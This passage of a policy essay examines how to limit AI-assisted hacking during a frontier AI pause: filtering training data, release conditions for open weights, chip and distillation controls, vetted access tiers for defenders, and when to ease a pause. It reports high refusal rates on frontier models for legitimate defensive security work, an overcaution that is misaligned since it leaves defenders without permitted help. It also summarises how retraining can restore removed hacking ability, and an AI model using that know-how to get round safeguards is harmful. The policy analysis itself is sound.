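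Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models the relevant passage, the models answered well. A further safeguard blocked this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage. The harm may be limited, because anyone who can find the passage can also read it without a model.

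Later research has tried to make removal more durable or more flexible. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to be worse at predicting such text. To restore a billion-parameter model's normal performance on medical text, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much retraining data as after filtering alone.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a model with detachable parts. During training, most of what the model learns about a sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, goes into a small, separate module. The developer could delete the cybersecurity module from the public weights and keep it in a closed version for vetted defenders. Amodei has cited this research as promising. Encouragingly, both this method and ordinary filtering removed knowledge more effectively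 as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but those models are all far smaller than GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion. The tests also simulated an attacker who retrained the model on only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a larger effort to recover part of the missing ability.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which retraining on those genomes improved some of the model's dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the retraining restored.

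### Kimi K3.1 Pro's missing hacking data

Hacking ability is harder to remove from a model than biology knowledge. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more post-training, and the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during that training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

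Moonshot then compared models on an in-house test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to run code of its choice on the target, with the usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results for two other open-weight models as well:

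| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the model was still very good at building exploits. The difference might be larger on a harder test, since the unfiltered version had little room to improve on this one. An attacker who wanted the missing ability could also download DeepSeek's model.

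Maier reports no attempt to retrain the released model, but retraining would probably restore the lost 9.5 points quickly, because a developer can create new practice tasks without the deleted material. GLM-5.3 improved rapidly through this kind of practice. Few criminals could retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, but once one capable group had done so, it could share the result.

O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering training data to work best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Some biological knowledge fits that description, but building exploits draws heavily on general programming skill, which developers want models to keep.

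### Conditions on release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that developers publish weights only if they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Most models would remain open. If a model crossed a safety threshold, the developer could offer downloads only to vetted researchers, much as medical databases do, or let people experiment with it without receiving the weights. Government AI institutes would develop the thresholds and tests.

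Voluntary restraint doesn't limit the spread of offensive capability, because developers judge risk differently. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make biological and similar weapons. Meanwhile, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on general benchmarks, according to Özcan and colleagues. Licenses also work poorly. Meta's license prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. GLM-5.3's license requires a security review only from companies that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model as a service, according to the Chinese news report *GLM-5.3*.

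In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei supports mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and startups, would be exempt. Amodei concedes that the tests would have to be global and include China. They would also need a fixed standard, so that risk could not build up through a series of small increases that each pass. The main drawback is that a threshold set too low would keep useful models from defenders who can't get trusted access to closed ones.

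China may limit some of this spread for its own reasons. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16, 2026. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find flaws. The commerce ministry's reasons include the risk of attacks on infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026).

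The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, including GLM-5.3, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Its effect on the next such model would depend on whether officials treat general-purpose weights with strong hacking ability as a restricted tool. A stricter reading is possible, because Chinese authorities reportedly talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

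### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Hugging Face already hosts security checks on the models it distributes. Özcan and colleagues describe a tool called Guardian that scans them for backdoors and similar threats. This protects people who download the models, but does nothing about an untampered model that is good at hacking. A rule aimed at misuse could require sites to take down copies retrained to remove safeguards. That would deter casual users, although determined ones would find the files elsewhere, as they did with LLaMA in 2023.

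Governments could restrict the use of weights that are already public by regulating cloud companies, because the best open-weight models are too large to run quickly on ordinary computers. They could require these companies to verify customers, look for signs of attacks and cut off offenders, as closed developers do.

There is little evidence yet that requiring compute providers to block misuse would work. No provider blocked Epoch AI's researchers when they used GLM-5.3 to build attacks on Firefox. Customers would lose some privacy, and crude filters could block defenders, as closed models' safeguards did during the Hugging Face investigation. The rules would not reach states with their own data centers or attackers willing to run models slowly on home machines.

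### Chips and distillation

American export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. Amodei considers them the most direct way to stop China from building more powerful models than the United States, and sees less misuse of open-weight models as a side benefit. AsiaOne reports that the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are finding workarounds. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin.

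Chip export controls affect post-training as well as the training of new models. Moonshot AI credits K3.1 Pro's gains to a much larger post-training run, so fewer chips would presumably have meant smaller gains. But K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both appeared while controls were in force, which suggests that the controls slow this work without stopping it. The controls also reduce American companies' sales and give China a stronger incentive to make its own chips. They hardly affect a criminal who needs only a few rented chips to run a finished model.

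Action against distillation has wider support. Amodei and the technology companies that defended open models in July favor targeted legal and commercial measures. Developers can ban suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning and sue. So far, bans have mostly made copying more expensive rather than stopping it, because resellers replace the banned accounts. Stricter identity checks would burden honest customers. American developers also can't prevent Chinese companies from distilling one another's open-weight models.

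### The dispute over bans

Amodei's statement responded to reports that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten, however, could not identify anyone openly leading a campaign to ban all open-weight models. Parts of the Trump administration disliked open models because the best ones were Chinese, but had not explicitly asked for a full ban. Most AI safety organizations stayed neutral.

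Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter in favor of open models, arguing that they widen access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. Amodei agreed with much of this, but not with the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers.

Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. Anthropic would benefit from a ban on cheap competitors, so Amodei's rejection of such a ban is more credible. But Anthropic would also benefit from the chip and distillation controls that he supports.

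Amodei's main argument against banning American companies from using these models is that the people who misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The ban would take tools from defenders but not from attackers. Moonshot adds that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. These are good arguments against a ban on use, but they are weaker against a ban on publishing dangerous new weights, because that would keep the weights from attackers too.

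Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thinks open weights probably can't last but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. Alexander argues that governments resist preparing for disasters but overreact after a small one, so a serious AI-assisted attack would bring a ban anyway. Alexander accepts that this could mean billions of dollars in damage from hacking, and admits that biological attacks might become far deadlier before a small one gave any warning. Waiting has another drawback during a pause, because a ban after the first disaster would stop the next release but leave the model behind the disaster in circulation.

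### Which measures would still work during a pause

The ranking below assumes that the leading closed developers have stopped building stronger models while others can continue.

| Rank | Measure | Effect during a frontier pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditions on release, including delays of several months | Strong, but only if China enforces them |
| 2 | Chip export controls | Moderate, and possible without China's consent |
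| 3 | Removing data or skills | Useful for biology, weak for hacking |
| 4 | Duties on cloud companies and hosting sites | Partial, but they reach weights already released |
| 5 | Action against distillation | Useful until followers match the frozen frontier |
| 6 | Two-week delays | Very small |
| 7 | Banning American companies from using open models | None on attackers, and a loss for defenders |

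The first policy is a cap on the hacking ability of models released with open weights, and a pause makes the level of the frozen closed models an obvious place to set it. If nobody could publish weights above that level, attackers would stop improving once they reached it, and defenders could catch up. Moonshot already says it aims not to extend the overall frontier of hacking ability with an open release. During a pause, that aim would amount to the same cap, but it binds only Moonshot, and Moonshot itself tests whether its models comply.

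Long delays before publishing weights would help even without a ceiling. In the earlier round-number model, defenders eventually face a 4.5-month backlog if open-weight developers advance at half speed. If those developers gave defenders access six months before publishing the weights, the backlog would settle at 1.5 months, half what it would be without a pause. A two-week delay would reduce it only to about 4.3 months. The defenders would have to include Western hospitals and software companies, which might hesitate to rely on a Chinese developer for early access.

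If China refused to enforce release conditions, chip controls would be the best remaining option, because followers with nobody to copy need chips to run their own experiments. The controls would weaken as China's chip production improved, so they suit a pause of a year or two better than a decade-long one.

Data removal and cloud monitoring also become less effective over a long pause. Attackers would have years to collect the missing material and retrain the same few models on it, and cheaper hardware would let more of them work without a cloud company.

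Action against distillation is most valuable at the start of a pause. Blocking distillation could delay a developer with a tenth of the leaders' budget by more than a year, according to the rough estimate given earlier, but only if the blocking began before the developer had collected the model outputs it needed.

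## Policies that keep defenders ahead during a pause

A pause on building stronger models need not stop anyone from using existing frontier models. Hospitals, banks and software companies could keep using them to find and fix flaws in their code, and many more could start. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, and defenders could do much of that work without a better model.

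Defenders limited to existing models would miss some flaws. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to search Firefox in the spring of 2026. In November, OpenAI reported that its newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found another 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Some may be in code written since the spring, but the older model probably missed others. A pause would leave flaws like these unfixed, but also hidden from most attackers, at least until somebody published an open-weight model that could find them.

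### Who gets the restricted models

According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted organizations and people can use Mythos.

When Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the June shutdown, it explained how the model's filters sort security requests:

- **Prohibited:** ransomware, malware and ways to avoid detection. Fable blocks these.
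- **High-risk dual use:** building exploits, testing a network by breaking into it, and finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Fable blocks these too.
- **Low-risk dual use:** finding flaws that other tools can already find. Fable allows many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction, as a safety margin.
- **Benign:** fixing known flaws, reading logs, and taking malware apart to see how it works. Fable should allow these.

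Defenders who need more access can apply to Anthropic's verification program, which has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, started earlier that year and sets the rules for Daybreak, the company's wider security program. In August, OpenAI divided Daybreak access into two tiers. Blue removes the outer filters from OpenAI's general-purpose models, and Red adds models trained for security work.

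| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Investigating attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorized break-in tests, building exploits | Organizations, up to 75 users each |
| Anthropic, Specialized | The same for power grids, payment systems and similar targets | Organizations, up to 25 users each |
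| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to attacks, checking patches | Organizations and individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced flaw research, confirming exploits, security testing | Organizations and individuals |

OpenAI's approach was more open at first. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The difference has since narrowed. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) aims to review Defense applications within two days, and individuals can qualify with a government identity document. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still admits individuals to its higher tier, which matters to independent researchers who build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious.

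Other defenders are left out in less obvious ways. Red Team applications take two weeks or more, and a small testing company without a recognized accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or police, and about places where a government could force a customer to hand over access. There are good reasons for both rules, but the second could exclude defenders across whole countries, even though they face the same attackers as everyone else.

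The R Street Institute argues that tiered access favors large companies, which can afford the lawyers and lobbyists to stay in favor. It wrote this before Anthropic opened Mythos to individuals, so the criticism now applies mainly to the higher tiers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. These decisions would matter more during a pause, because a defender denied the best model could not expect a better public one a few months later.

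Developers can give a model's results to defenders who would never pass the vetting to use the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanning service in which Mythos 5 searches a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask it for an exploit. Anthropic is also helping security companies build Mythos into their own products, and OpenAI started a similar partner program in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Receiving results this way is probably the best option for a hospital with no security researchers, although someone still has to review and install each patch.

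### Refusals of legitimate work

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders face high refusal rates on frontier models. The published numbers don't show how high the rates are for ordinary defensive work.

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login, and counted how many each model completed:

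| Model | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For this kind of work, Blue access is hardly better than none. But a developer has reason to refuse the requests. One asked for a tool to get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies, which a thief would want at least as much as a security tester would. Blue may still serve most defenders well, because they spend their time on log analysis and patching.

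Value The Markets' *Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic as saying that more than 95% of conversations with Fable 5 never trigger the switch to a weaker model. Because most users never ask about security, this overall figure could hide a much higher rate of switching among those who do. If one conversation in ten touched on a filtered subject, nearly half of those could trigger the switch and the figure would still be true. Anthropic also warns approved members of its verification program that the filters may still block permitted work.

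### Training narrow security models

A pause could exempt training meant for defense. The nearest existing example is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on security tasks. OpenAI used it to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could have combined, and more than 400 serious flaws in the core of a popular operating system. An early user at the security company SpecterOps said that in under a day the model had finished work that earlier models had failed to resolve over weeks of intermittent effort.

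OpenAI judged that the extra training did not raise the model's overall danger level, and rated both Sol and the Cyber version "High". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines that rating as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. An exemption for this kind of training would let defenders gain new capabilities during a pause. If the resulting model stayed closed, defenders would also have a tool that attackers lacked, which matters most for threats that existing models can't counter.

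The objection is that the same training improves attack. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and chain exploits, and it beat Sol at building exploits on ExploitGym. It did worse than Sol on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing useful reports about them, apparently because some of its reports were too short. It also trailed Sol on ExploitBench under the standard limits, so the training did not improve every offensive skill. These results give little support for calling such a model defensive.

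*Bot Mutiny* reports that the next version, GPT-6 Cyber, built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for Sol using the same harness, and that OpenAI rates it "Critical". The narrow training does not account for all of the improvement, because GPT-6 Cyber is based on Astra, a stronger general model that had already reached critical hacking ability in tests. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* states that the company trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. That should reduce accidents, but it would not stop a dishonest customer who sets bad limits.

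A narrower exemption could cover only patching, translating old code into safer languages, and detecting intrusions. Landolt and colleagues' simulations suggest that better patching would help defenders more than most other improvements. But rules based on a developer's purpose would be easy to abuse, and training on ordinary programming tasks can also make a model better at hacking. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better than Kimi K3 at building exploits, even though Moonshot had removed the security tasks from its training.

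An exemption for security training would be safer if it depended on tests of the finished model. An independent tester could measure how well the model builds exploits before and after the extra training, and the developer could keep the new version only if its score had barely risen. This rule would exclude some useful tools, since confirming that a flaw is serious often means building an exploit for it. Without the rule, though, the exemption would let frontier models keep getting better at hacking throughout the pause.

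### Shortening the patch gap

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues recommend even faster releases. They also advise developers to keep security fixes private until they can ship them, move fixes out of test versions sooner, and avoid publishing several fixes together if an attacker could combine the flaws. They do not measure how much any of these steps reduces exposure.

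A simple calculation suggests that weekly releases could help a lot. Suppose fixes become public at random times, each goes into the next release, and an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an exploit. With releases every four weeks, the attacker could use the exploit for about 12 days on average before the fix shipped. With weekly releases, that falls to less than two days. The benefit disappears if fixes wait in a test version for weeks, as many of Firefox's did in Anthropic's experiment.

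Frequent updates aren't enough on their own. A nearly weekly release schedule did not prevent any of GLM-5.3's six attacks on Firefox, but it did shorten the useful life of each exploit and force the attacker to pay again for each new version. That expense might discourage a teenager but not a ransomware gang. At about $1,000 per version, keeping up with weekly releases for a year would cost $52,000, compared with $13,000 for releases every four weeks.

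There is a stronger case for keeping fixes private, because without published fixes GLM-5.3 would have had to find the flaws itself. But the secrecy ends when the update ships. Attackers can then compare the released program before and after the patch, as Mythos Preview did with Windows, while many users still haven't installed the update. Open-source projects would also lose some of the outside review that catches bad fixes, and small ones may have no private place to work on fixes.

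Money for maintainers addresses an earlier delay, the time between a vulnerability report and a fix. In April, Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security and committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. In August it added $35 million in credits for patching open-source projects, automating that work, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. It has not yet reported results from the August fund.

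The best evidence that funding would help is indirect. Businesses with paid staff fixed flaws much faster in the spring than open-source maintainers did, although the two groups differ in many ways besides pay. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down probably lacked time more than models, and credits don't buy time directly. If each person were paid $100,000 a year, the $4 million in donations would employ 40 people for one year, while Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects.

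### Paying for defensive computing

Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run once written, so a company can use it everywhere. The best AI models cost money every time they run, and they do better when they run for longer. Withers (2025) argues in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, that this could favor attackers, because a defender has to pay to protect every system while an attacker can spend heavily on a few.

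Suppose a company has 1,000 systems and an attacker spends $1,000 searching each of ten of them, or $10,000 in total. The company would have to spend $1 million to search every system equally hard.

Withers also gives reasons defenders might have the advantage. AI can watch a large network continuously and respond at the speed of an automated attack, and defenders can share tools and information about threats more freely than attackers who work in secret. In the example, if 900 of the company's 1,000 systems run software that a million other organizations also use, one thorough search and one patch can protect everyone who uses it. The company then has to pay in full only for the 100 systems that run its own software.

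A pause would change these costs in the defenders' favor, at least at first. The price of a given level of ability falls quickly, but defenders who want the best model must keep paying for new ones. If the frontier stood still, the best model would become cheap too, as long as developers were still allowed to train cheaper equivalents. Prices have already fallen while models improved. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

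Computing would get cheaper for attackers too, so it matters whether deeper searches keep finding new flaws. If the frozen model can find only a limited number in a system, a defender who can afford a thorough search will eventually find nearly all of them, and the attacker's extra spending is wasted. Withers thinks complex software has an effectively inexhaustible supply of flaws. If so, an attacker who uses cheaper computing to search ten times as hard will keep finding ones the defender missed. A single fixed model can probably find fewer flaws than a series of improving ones, which is another reason a pause might help.

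Cheaper tokens don't guarantee that poorer defenders will catch up. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* observes that companies use more tokens as prices fall, so their total bills rise and the gap between rich and poor defenders widens. Subsidies could narrow that gap, such as the $1 billion in credits that OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders, which is ten times Anthropic's April commitment. A pause would also leave the leading developers with chips they had meant to use for training, and an agreement could require them to lend some to defenders. That capacity should go first to securing software that many organizations share, because each fix there protects the most people, and then to hospitals and utilities that can't pay to search their own systems.

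### When to ease a pause

A pause could include a condition for ending early, such as an open-weight model reaching the level of the frozen frontier. The round-number model used earlier gives a rough estimate of how well this would work. Open-weight models start six months behind the frontier, defenders need nine months to harden against each new level, and the defenders' usual backlog is three months. Suppose open-weight developers catch up at month 6 by copying, then advance at half speed. After the pause ends, the leaders advance at their normal speed, and open-weight developers continue at half speed until they are six months behind again.

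| Pause ends | Open-weight models at that point | Largest backlog | Backlog returns to three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | Three months behind | 3 months | Never exceeds it |
| Month 6 | Level | 4.5 months | Month 18 |
| Month 8 | One month ahead | 4.5 months | Month 22 |
| Month 12 | Three months ahead | 4.5 months | Month 30 |

Ending the pause when open-weight models catch up is too late to prevent a larger backlog, but the backlog then stays above three months for only half a year, compared with a year and a half if the pause runs for the full 12 months. To prevent the larger backlog altogether, the leaders would have to restart development while open-weight models were still three months behind.

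But that early restart would be a mistake if open-weight developers could only copy frontier models. Even a restart at month 6 would shorten the defenders' quiet period to three months, compared with nine in a 12-month pause. Until open-weight models catch up with the frontier, it is hard to tell from their scores whether their developers can go further on their own.

Ending the pause only after open-weight models have clearly surpassed the frozen frontier avoids cutting short a harmless pause. In the example, waiting until they are one month ahead makes the larger backlog last four months longer. In practice the wait would be longer, because current tests can't reliably detect a month of progress. A clear lead on several private tests would be better evidence than one high score. Government institutes such as CAISI and AISI should run those tests, since the paused companies would profit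 from an early restart.

If open-weight developers advanced at full speed during a pause and the leaders restarted only when those developers caught up, defenders would regain none of their head start unless the leaders moved faster than before. If negotiators expected this, their agreement would need to limit open-weight developers from the beginning.

Supporters of a pause have a more basic objection. They mostly fear losing control of stronger models, and an automatic restart would let any developer outside the agreement end the pause by publishing one file. Easing the pause in stages would give that developer less power:

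1. When open-weight models draw level, closed developers relax their filters for defenders. Anthropic already tries to block only the flaw-finding that other widely available models can't do, so its own reasoning would support this.
2. If open-weight models pass the frozen frontier, developers may train narrow models for patching, with tests to check that exploit-building has not improved.
3. If attacks still outpace repairs, developers may build a stronger general model and give vetted defenders the first six months with it.

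The first stage adds little risk, because attackers could already download a model that does the same work. The third stage would effectively end the pause, so anyone who wants a long pause has a strong reason to secure a cap on open-weight releases before the pause starts.
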